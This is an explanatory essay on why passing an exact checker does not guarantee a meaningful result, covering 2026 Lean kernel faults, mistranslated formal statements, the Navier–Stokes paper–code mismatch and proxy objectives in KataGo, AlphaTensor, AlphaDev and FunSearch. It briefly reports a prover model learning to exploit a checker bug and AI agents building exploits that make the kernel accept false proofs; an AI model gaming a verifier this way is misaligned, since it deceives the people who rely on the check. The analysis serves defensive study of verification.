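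Lean's developers now recommend *comparator*, which takes a trusted statement and an untrusted solution. It processes the solution in a sandbox and checks that it proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that comparator would have stopped the `apply?` bug. That seems too pessimistic, because comparator restricts the axioms, and the axiom list was enough to expose the fakes in Vamshi and Yang's audit.

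### The kernel faults of 2026

Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. A proof of False would yield a proof of every other statement, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False is unsound.

On 22 July the developers released a fix for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Some definitions in Lean hide their contents from later proofs, and the kernel had not checked those contents for stray variables, which are names that refer to nothing. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, only a hostile metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this, and such a program has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was not affected.

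The next fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. According to the developers' postmortem, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix within an hour.

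The fault was in how the kernel handled data types. A Lean user defines a type by listing the rules for building its values. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by another list of numbers. Here "numbers" is a parameter, which a user could replace with "words". A definition can also have a parameter that none of its rules mentions. When a new type contains lists or similar collections of itself, the kernel first rewrites the definition into simpler ones and checks those. An unmentioned parameter disappears in the rewriting, so the kernel never checked what the user had put there.

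Lean's front end, which normally passes definitions to the kernel, does check the parameter, but Kumar's file bypassed it by using a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel. Unlike the fault of 22 July, this one also worked against comparator (release notes, Lean 2026). According to the postmortem, the error was in the program and not in the logic it implements. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* now checks that a kernel examines parameters of this kind.

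In August the developers fixed several more faults, listed in the notes to version 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026). One involved Lean's rule that all proofs of a statement are interchangeable. A file that could extract different data from two proofs of the same statement would produce a contradiction, so the kernel has to determine whether it is dealing with a proof. When the kernel's test was inconclusive, it returned "no" instead of stopping with an error, and the kernel then allowed the extraction. A separate change corrected an old copy of the same test elsewhere in the kernel. Interval arithmetic avoids this mistake because it reports an inconclusive result as a separate answer.

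Another fault arose even though each of the kernel's answers was correct. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal. It never accepts expressions that differ, but it sometimes fails to recognise a pair that are equal. To save time, it stored the pairs it had matched and linked them, so that if a = b and b = c, it also accepted a = c. That inference is valid, but it meant the kernel could fail to match a and c at one point and match them later. A specially written file used this change to build a definition whose type disagreed with its behaviour. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the fault with the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then produced two separate exploits. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

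The other faults were outside the kernel's own code. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory a file could make that count overflow. The kernel would then use memory it had already released, and an attacker could turn the error into a proof of False. Lean also uses the GMP library for arithmetic on very large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's official portable version for Linux had used GMP 6.1.2.

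The table shows the results for two other checkers. *nanoda* is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, and *lean4lean* is a kernel written in Lean itself. A dash marks a result that the developers did not report.

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (July) | a week-old version accepted Kumar's file | same fault |
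| Test for proofs (August) | accepted the false proof | believed unaffected |
| Linked equalities (August) | rejected both exploits | — |
| Memory count (August) | unaffected | — |

Kumar's file got past nanoda through an unrelated bug. The old version of nanoda did check the parameter but did not fully check expressions that read one field of a record. The file had such an expression in the place that the official kernel never examined. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

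### What each defence leaves open

A small kernel gives reviewers less code to read, and the August fixes added more internal checks. When the kernel derives rules for computing with a new data type, it now checks those rules separately. But the official kernel's 8,000 lines do not include the memory system or the arithmetic library, GMP, and a fault in either can make the kernel unsound. By default, the kernel now rejects numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, partly because GMP has had less testing at that size.

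*Exporting* a proof means writing it out as plain data that a checker reads without running anything the author wrote. This blocks hostile metaprograms, including the exploit of 22 July. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Breitner called the Lean Kernel Arena, which feeds exported proofs to many checkers, "a nice safe walled garden", but added that it was only one part of the solution. An export does not protect against a kernel that misreads the data. According to Lean's release notes, some of the summer's faults still affect exported proofs unless the user also runs an external checker.

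Someone also has to process the author's file to produce the export, so comparator uses a sandbox. According to comparator's documentation on Reservoir, users must still trust the operating system, the hardware and the sandbox. The sandbox had a known weakness, and comparator includes a separate guard against it. Users who download a ready-made copy of Mathlib must also trust that nobody has changed its definitions.

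An independent kernel helps because two programs by different authors are unlikely to have the same bug. When two kernels disagree, their developers also learn of a bug that, according to Lean (2026), neither kernel would catch alone. The extra check is fast, since nanoda takes about half as long as the official kernel on the whole of Mathlib. But kernels that share code can have the same bugs, as when lean4lean had the unchecked-parameter fault because its author had ported that part from the official code. A file can also exploit different bugs in two programs at once, as Kumar's did. An independent kernel has to be up to date too, which is why Lean's developers urge anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean.

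In late November 2026 the arena, which Lean hosts, had 36 checkers, including several versions of the same programs. It tested them on 97 invalid proofs, many of them modelled on past bugs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97. Nine of the others accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. A perfect score shows that a checker is free of these known faults, but not that it is free of undiscovered ones.

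A checker with its own proof of soundness could rule out unknown faults too. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presents lean4lean as a step in that direction. Because the program is written in Lean, he can prove theorems about it. He wrote a formal description of Lean's logic and proved that parts of the kernel follow it. In his tests, lean4lean could check all of Mathlib and took 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. In the arena it rejected seven of 150 valid proofs, which is inconvenient but does not make it unsound.

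The proof covers only part of the program, and the July fault was in a part that Carneiro had ported. Even a complete proof would show only that the program follows the formal description of Lean's logic, and someone would still have to check that this description is correct. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove that its own logic is free of contradictions unless that logic is contradictory. Lean4lean runs on the same memory system as the official kernel, so a proof about its source code doesn't rule out an overflowing count.

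### How much the faults weaken the argument

None of these cases refutes the argument that a strange answer is a real result if it passes an exact check, because the argument assumes a sound checker and each of these checkers was unsound. But whether a particular program is sound at a particular time is an empirical question, and a reader needs evidence that it is.

How much evidence a kernel's acceptance provides depends on the claim, because even a small false-accept rate is serious when genuine proofs are rare. If one in 10,000 files claiming to disprove the Collatz conjecture is genuine, and one in 1,000 exploits an unknown kernel fault, about ten of every eleven accepted disproofs are fake. If a second kernel accepts only one in a hundred of those fakes, about one in eleven of the disproofs that pass both kernels is fake. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the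 second kernel is as likely to catch an exploit written against the first as any other exploit, which was not true of Kumar's file. Acceptance by the same kernel is much stronger evidence for a routine lemma that most experts expect to be true, because genuine proofs of such lemmas are common.

How much checking a proof needs also depends on how it was produced. Someone who writes a proof in the normal way is very unlikely to hit one of the July or August faults, since they required unusual input that a person or model had to construct. The blue check marks and a list of axioms are enough for such a proof. Proofs from a model trained on Lean's verdicts should go through comparator, because such a model can learn to exploit a bug with no hostile person involved, as DeepSeek's prover did with `apply?`. A file that claims to settle a famous problem, or wins a prize, should also pass current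 versions of nanoda and at least one more kernel that doesn't share code with the others.

An exact checker also makes it easy to recover when someone finds a fault, because results can be rechecked without repeating the search. The arena's largest test is a copy of Mathlib, which the official kernel checks in about 34 minutes. The repaired official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept it, so no theorem in that copy depended on the faults of 2026.

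## When the wrong statement is proved

A kernel checks a proof only against the statement in the Lean file, so if the author mistranslates the problem, even a flawless kernel will accept a proof of the mistranslation. A second kernel doesn't help, because it checks the same wrong statement.

### How a hard problem becomes easy

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. It resisted proof for more than a century. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

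```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) : ∃ p q : ℕ,
    p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧
    (p - q) ^ 2 ≤ 4
```

In words, for every N there are two different primes above N whose squared difference is at most 4. In ordinary arithmetic this is equivalent to the conjecture. But ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and Lean's subtraction on them stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. For any prime p above N and any larger prime q, p − q = 0, so the last condition holds. The theorem then follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the statement is true. Neither the theorem's name nor a comment quoting the conjecture affects the check. Writing `((p : ℤ) - q) ^ 2` makes Lean subtract integers, which can be negative, and restores the intended problem.

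Division causes similar trouble. Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n ≥ 2, 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z for some positive whole numbers x, y and z. Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, so 4/n is 0 for every n above 4, and x = y = z = 2 makes the right side 0 + 0 + 0. The cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are also easy.

Leaving out a condition makes a theorem easier to prove if the condition restricts a number the prover gets to choose, but if it restricts a number the theorem covers in general, leaving it out makes the theorem stronger and often false. Legendre's conjecture is that for every n ≥ 1 there is a prime between n² and (n + 1)². Without "n ≥ 1", the statement fails at n = 0, because there is no prime between 0 and 1. A system that may answer with a disproof, as AlphaProof could, would then disprove this version in a line or two without settling the actual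 conjecture.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five widely used collections of Lean problems, including miniF2F and ProofNet. They checked 13 versions of these collections, with about 10,000 problems in total. Their programs search each statement for risky operations, such as subtraction of natural numbers or division, and try to prove that each one is safe, for example because the divisor is never zero. The programs report an operation only when that attempt fails. Other programs look for numerical counterexamples to the theorem or for hypotheses that contradict one another.

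The programs reported 4,833 findings, and 398 came with a proof that something was wrong. That is about 4 for every 100 problems, but it isn't an error rate, because the versions overlap and one bad problem can count several times. Many of the other findings may be false alarms. The programs also can't detect a statement that is sensible but describes a different problem.

The audit sorts faults by whether they come from the translation, the scoring, or later changes to Lean and its library. One CombiBench problem involved the smallest period N of a sequence, which the translator expressed as "no number below N is a period". But shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing, so 0 always counted as a period. The hypotheses therefore contradicted one another, which made the theorem trivial to prove.

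One ProverBench problem was wrong before it was translated into Lean. It gave the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n, where u = y − 2x, with x and u swapped. The Lean version then left out the definition of u and claimed that the equation holds for every n at once. No prover could prove this statement, so the fault lowered scores, whereas the CombiBench fault could raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues confirmed on corrected subsets that faults both raise and lower scores.

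It can be hard to tell whether a hypothesis is missing, even for people who are looking for the error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' leading example is an exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. The result holds in any dimension by the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three usual axioms, so the omission only makes the exercise more general. They say, however, that the theorem needs the condition.

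Open problems have the same weakness, which is how DeepMind's agent could prove Lean versions of two Erdős problems that are still open.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 1934 Jean Leray showed that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody knew whether every such flow stays smooth forever or whether the speed can become infinite after a finite time (a *blow-up*). The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

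On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a blow-up can occur. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports the company's statement that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published his own results with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster said OpenAI had started on the problem only after hearing about his work, and an OpenAI researcher called his allegations "false and inflammatory". Both sides relied on Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean check had not finished, and describes Lean as a way to claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

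OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean repository that it said formalized the paper's results. Four weeks later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the paper and the repository do not match.

One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which takes a smooth function F on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined) and finds the function whose derivative in a certain direction is F. According to the paper, controlling m derivatives of the solution requires controlling m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. Both arguments split F into waves, numbered by pairs of whole numbers k, and add up a bound for each wave. The paper's bounds shrink like 1/|k|³ and Lean's like 1/|k|⁴. In two dimensions any power above 2 gives a finite sum, so the paper's stronger claim is probably correct, but Lean has not checked it.

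The other mismatch is more substantial. To show that two solutions of the equations are the same, the paper bounds a quantity involving the difference in their pressures. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference in velocity, whereas the bound proved in Lean also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space. To prove its bound, the paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses only a simpler fact about these operators, so it doesn't check whether the paper applied the theorem correctly.

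Such mismatches are likely because an AI system drafts a Lean proof using the paper as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. If a step in the paper is wrong, the system has to find another way. Bastounis and colleagues tested this by giving ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was correct.

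Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That would explain the mismatch between the paper and the code, but it would also mean that the proof in the paper has not passed a machine check.

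The study covers two passages in detail, and there may be other mismatches. Its preliminary look at OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, suggested that the proof very likely has similar problems. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities is in general harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. This doesn't prevent someone from comparing one lemma with one Lean theorem.

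The theorem looks secure. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed in September that the paper was technically correct, though very hard to read. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The written proof still needs ordinary refereeing before anyone relies on its lemmas.

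### A correct theorem that may not answer the question

A later OpenAI claim raised doubt about whether the right theorem had been proved. On 26 October the company said that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is half of another Millennium problem. The theory underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists to compare the Lean statement with the problem. Mint reports in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that on 10 November they said they were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

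Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem text excludes this kind of result. Under that text, "weak existence", a proof that some limit of approximations exists, doesn't count unless further work establishes properties of that limit. If Woit has described the theorem correctly, the claim to have solved half the problem is too strong. The theorem may still matter, since Edward Witten, who helped write the official text, called the proof a "very important milestone". Lean can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the problem asks.

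### A verified program with two bugs

The question of what a proof covers also arises in software. lean-zip is a version of the widely used compression library zlib, written in Lean with proofs of correctness. A programmer found two bugs in it by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of unusual inputs. Both bugs "sat outside the boundary of what the proofs cover", according to the programmer's article, as quoted by commenters on Hacker News.

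One bug, in the part that reads archive files, let an input exhaust the computer's memory. Nobody had written a specification for that part. A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Proving this can't exclude the bug, because the specification doesn't limit how much memory the program may use on a malformed archive that no compressor would produce.

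The other bug was a heap buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs. In a heap buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The proofs assume that the runtime works correctly.

Several commenters objected that the article's title wrongly suggested a flaw in Lean's proofs. Others replied that users run the whole program and don't care which part crashes. The objectors are right about the theorems, which remain true after someone fixes the two bugs. But the second argument is the better guide for anyone deciding whether to install the program, because an attacker can choose which part to attack.

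### Definitions that many people share

A short theorem can depend on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them changes its meaning. In *MENTA v6* (González, 2025), a newcomer to the Lean forum announced a complete formalization, with no `sorry` in it, of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Another user soon pointed to a comment that labelled the code's version of the zeta function, the central object of the conjecture, a stub, and a theorem about a placeholder doesn't establish anything about the real function.

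Mathlib reduces this risk because many people use and review its definitions. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. They also used the surrounding theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a classical result that they probably could not have proved from a wrong definition. Every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it is normally undefined. The formal hypothesis therefore excludes that point.

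According to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*, Alpöge published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and two independent tools confirmed that its statement matched the one in Mathlib. Nobody therefore had to evaluate a statement written by the prover's own side.

Many problems have no standard statement of this kind. In January 2026 members of the Lean community discussed an earlier claim about Navier–Stokes that used an existing formal version of the problem. One of them, Tomas Skrivan, remembered the source of that version as mostly AI-generated, with "lots of issues". Shared definitions also carry a risk, since an error in one would affect every theorem that uses it.

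### Judging a formal claim

Four questions cover most of what can go wrong between a problem and a Lean proof.

1. **Does the file prove exactly the stated theorem?** Anyone with a sufficiently powerful computer and some experience of Lean can run comparator to find out. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, compiled Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem himself, reports The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Lean's developers and volunteers checked the 17-million-line Riemann proof with several kernels in about a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
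2. **Does the theorem say what the problem asks?** This takes someone who knows the subject and someone who reads Lean, who may be the same person. They have to read the statement and every definition behind it that doesn't come from Mathlib. If the whole statement is already in Mathlib, this may take minutes. The Yang–Mills committee took two weeks, and its answer is still in dispute.
3. **Does the statement behave sensibly in easy cases?** A Lean user can try 0 and 1, look for subtractions and divisions of natural numbers, and ask a prover to disprove the statement. Lecture slides from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, also advise asking whether anything satisfies the hypotheses. For a short statement this is probably an afternoon's work.
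4. **Does anyone rely on more than the theorem?** If other researchers will use the paper's lemmas, a specialist has to compare them with the Lean versions or referee them in the usual way. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the two doubtful passages in the Navier–Stokes paper, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. They still had to confirm the answers by hand, which they call "delicate and highly time consuming".

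The length of a proof makes little difference to the second and third questions, since a proof of millions of lines can end in a one-line statement. The fourth question takes longer to answer as the paper grows, and OpenAI left that work to its readers in the Navier–Stokes case.

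## When the objective is met exactly and the aim is missed

The argument for accepting a strange answer that passes an exact check also depends on the specification describing what people wanted. Even if the checker is sound and the specification contains no mistakes, it may describe only a proxy for what they wanted. Go programs, matrix schemes, sorting routines and packing rules all provide examples.

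### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo learns by playing against itself and training its network to predict whether it will win. Winning those games is a proxy for playing well against anyone. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this proxy by building *adversaries*, programs trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. An adversary could query KataGo's network for its reply in any position, but it could make only legal moves.

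The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It took one corner and left stray stones in the area that KataGo surrounded. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. The Tromp–Taylor rules, which programs often use, leave every stone on the board and give a player an empty area only if no opposing stones border it. KataGo therefore scored no points for most of its territory.

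KataGo lost under rules it was trained and configured to use, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-like play, so the win is less of a technicality than it looks. KataGo's developer estimated that games under rules like these made up a few per cent of its training data, or as much as 20 per cent if minor differences are ignored.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory that it could not lose even if it passed every turn. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, which was about as strong as the original in ordinary play. But the new rule created a weakness in positions with a *seki*, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass. In one such position the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the defended version had to play into the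 seki and lost by 25.5.

A second adversary, trained against the defended version, exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 *visits* (roughly the number of positions the search examines for each move), which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on a fast home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

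One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned the cyclic attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Others have since used the attack against several other strong programs.

The adversary wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo but loses to amateurs. Anyone who had trained it to get a strong Go player would have ended up with a poor one, despite the win rate. Wang and colleagues were looking for weaknesses in KataGo, so for them the same result was a discovery. For KataGo's developer, it showed that training had fallen short of its aim, because after years of self-play the program misjudges a shape that people quickly learn to handle.

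### Defences that stop only the last attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a retrained network that used very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about 50 per cent to its training compute, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

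In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. All three defended programs played at 65,536 visits a move.

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training on known attack positions, to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

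All of these adversaries used versions of the cyclic attack that a person would find similar. Another adversary used an unrelated trick to win 91 per cent of games against KataGo's late-2023 network, though only at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped KataGo from recapturing.

Defending against a fixed attack took little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Finding those attacks takes most of the compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

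### Winning by half a point

AlphaGo's reward in self-play was the same for a win by half a point as for a win by fifty. If it estimates that one move has a 95 per cent chance of leading to a narrow win and another has a 94 per cent chance of leading to a 20-point win, it chooses the first. Late in a game, it may therefore give up points that a human would keep.

Ignoring the margin of victory is not a failure if the aim is to win, because the rules of Go attach no value to it. But a viewer can't tell from the score how much stronger the program is. Black's lead of a few points when Lee resigned game 2 doesn't mean that the game was close. A student who copies a move that AlphaGo rates at a 95 per cent chance of winning may also lose, because that estimate assumes that AlphaGo plays the rest of the game.

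### Fewer multiplications and faster programs

AlphaTensor's usual reward subtracted one point for each multiplication and ignored additions. But additions matter even if we only count operations. Ordinary multiplication of two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications and n³ − n² additions. One step of Strassen's method, which uses seven multiplications and 18 additions of half-size blocks, takes fewer total operations only if n is greater than 15.

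Fast schemes usually save time only on much larger matrices, because fetching numbers from memory can take longer than the arithmetic and the standard libraries are already tuned to fetch as little as possible. *A Framework for Practical Parallel Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2014) timed many fast schemes against MKL, Intel's tuned library, and all of them were faster for large enough matrices. Strassen's was usually the fastest for square matrices, and schemes with a matching shape did best for long, thin ones. The gains shrank when many processor cores shared the work. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that any recursive version of Strassen's method becomes faster only at sizes so large that it is impractical on any machine.

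The 48-product scheme for 4 × 4 matrices has a lower exponent than Strassen's, but it needs more additions. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced the number of operations besides products from 315 to 204. Two steps of Winograd's version of Strassen's scheme need 49 products and 156 other operations. If both schemes are applied recursively down to single numbers, these counts imply that the 48-product scheme does less arithmetic only for n × n matrices with n above about 24 million. A matrix of that size would take up nearly 5 petabytes at 8 bytes a number.

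It makes more sense to use the scheme once and multiply the blocks in the ordinary way. The 48-product scheme then saves one block multiplication but adds 48 block additions, so it needs fewer operations only from about n = 100. The saving is at most 1/49, about 2 per cent, and extra memory traffic could easily cancel it.

An algorithm that uses fewer operations can be less accurate. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) compares bounds on rounding error. One bound grows as n^2.335 for the most accurate 48-product scheme, n^2.772 for Strassen's original algorithm and n³ for Winograd's version, which uses fewer additions than Strassen's. Another bound, expressed in terms of the largest entry of each matrix, is slightly better for Strassen's algorithm (n^3.585) than for the 48-product scheme (n^3.605). On random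 matrices, the measured errors followed the ranking given by the first bound. The more accurate 48-product scheme needs 284 operations besides its 48 multiplications, compared with 230 for an earlier version.

The 48-product scheme is therefore a discovery about the number of products, which mathematicians study because it determines the exponent of matrix multiplication. There is little evidence so far that the scheme makes programs faster.

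Fawzi and colleagues also used running time as the reward, for an Nvidia V100 and a Google TPU v2, and AlphaTensor found schemes that multiplied large matrices faster on those chips than human-designed schemes did. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* notes that these schemes may use as many products as Strassen's and still run faster, because their order of operations suits the chip's memory and compiler.

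### Shorter code and faster code

Length is a good proxy for running time in branchless sorting routines, because the processor executes every instruction, but a poor one in routines with branches, where any one input uses only some of the instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues trained AlphaDev on routines with branches in separate runs, once to reduce length and once to reduce measured time. The table shows the improvement over the human benchmark from each run. VarSort3 sorts up to three items, VarSort4 up to four and VarSort5 up to five, while VarInt decodes a compact number format.

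| Routine | Instructions | Saving in length | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarSort3 | 33 to 21 | 36% | 4% |
| VarSort4 | 66 to 37 | 44% | 5% |
| VarSort5 | 115 to 63 | 45% | 6% |
| VarInt | 31 to 27 | 13% | 67% |

The savings in length and time come from different programs, so the table doesn't show how fast the shortest programs were. It does show that the saving in length was a poor guide to the saving in time. VarInt had the smallest saving in length but by far the largest in time.

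Even without branches, a routine's length is only a rough guide to its speed, as Neri's faster 18-instruction routine showed. AlphaDev saved one instruction in sorting three items, which is a real discovery about how short a correct routine can be, but it doesn't make the routine the fastest.

The benefit also depends on the data. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) built AlphaDev's short routines into quicksort, a standard method that splits a list into ever smaller parts. With routines for three to eight items, quicksort ran about 1.25 times as fast on random lists of 10,000 items, and the gain shrank for longer lists. Either the routines for three to five items or those for six to eight, used alone, gave almost no gain on random lists. On already sorted lists, the routines for six to eight items made quicksort about 1.5 times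 as fast, even with a million items.

### Packing rules fitted to their instances

In *online bin packing*, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The aim is to use few bins. A program can check exactly whether a packing is valid and count its bins. The usual rule of thumb, *best fit*, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

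FunSearch evolved a rule for choosing the bin. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that FunSearch used five training instances from OR1, a standard collection. The rule beat the best hand-designed rules on unseen OR1 instances and on three related collections, which had different numbers of items but drew item sizes from the same distribution. FunSearch also evolved a rule for items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a common statistical model.

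The distribution of item sizes matters because a rule can use it to anticipate future items. Suppose bins hold 10 units, no item is smaller than 4, and items of size 5, 4, 5 and 6 arrive in that order. Best fit puts the 4 with the first 5, which leaves a gap of 1 that no item can fill, and it needs three bins. A rule that avoids small gaps starts a new bin for the 4 and needs only two bins, 5 + 5 and 4 + 6. But if smaller items are possible and the sequence is 5, 4 and 1, best fit needs one bin and the other rule needs two.

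*Beyond the Hype* therefore took five rules that language models had evolved and tested them on many more instances from more varied sources. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) reports that an extensive benchmark of such rules found that many of them overfit and did poorly outside narrow clusters of instances. The gains on OR1 were real, but they don't show that the rules are better for bin packing in general. A rule may work well for someone whose items resemble the training instances, but its advantage may disappear on other items, and the score on the original instances doesn't show whether it will.

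### Three remedies and their costs

Adding a second measure usually takes the least work. A team that scores matrix schemes by products can also count additions and compute an error bound, with very little extra computation per candidate. But the measures can conflict, and then someone has to decide how many extra additions a given gain in accuracy is worth. The second measure may also be only a proxy. The two error bounds, for example, rank the same schemes differently. Adding a rule to the program itself can also cause new failures, as when KataGo's restriction on passing led directly to its losses in seki.

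Held-out instances show whether a result carries over, if they differ from the training instances in the ways that future cases will. Unseen OR1 instances test whether a rule memorised five examples, but not whether it depends on the distribution of item sizes. For bin packing, collecting varied instances takes more effort than scoring a rule on them. In Go, the held-out case is an opponent that nobody has yet trained. Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, a seventh of what KataGo's own training had used. A held-out set also becomes less informative once people train against it, as KataGo's record against the old adversary showed.

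Directly measuring what people value avoids the proxy but is slow and noisy. For AlphaDev, Mankowitz and colleagues timed programs on 100 machines and took the fifth percentile of the timings, probably because interference from other programs tends to make a run slower. Neri subtracted the time his test loop spent reading the numbers, because that overhead would have hidden part of the difference between the routines. Timings from one chip may not hold on another. Measurement can still be worth the effort at the scale of a large company. Davis relays DeepMind's report that AlphaEvolve's work on dividing up matrix multiplications cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, though he says he lacked the information to evaluate the claim.

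A team can run fewer timing tests by using program length as a proxy for speed during the search, then timing only the best few hundred candidates. This works for branchless code, where the fastest programs are likely to be among the shortest, but not for code with branches, where the search may discard the fastest program because it is too long.

### Whether a true result may still find a use

Defenders of such results can fairly reply that the results are true, and that true results often turn out to have uses nobody planned. Strassen's scheme saves little for small matrices but beats a tuned library on large ones. The cyclic attack gave KataGo's developer new training positions. The number of other operations in the 48-product scheme fell by a third within sixteen months, and more work may make the scheme practical.

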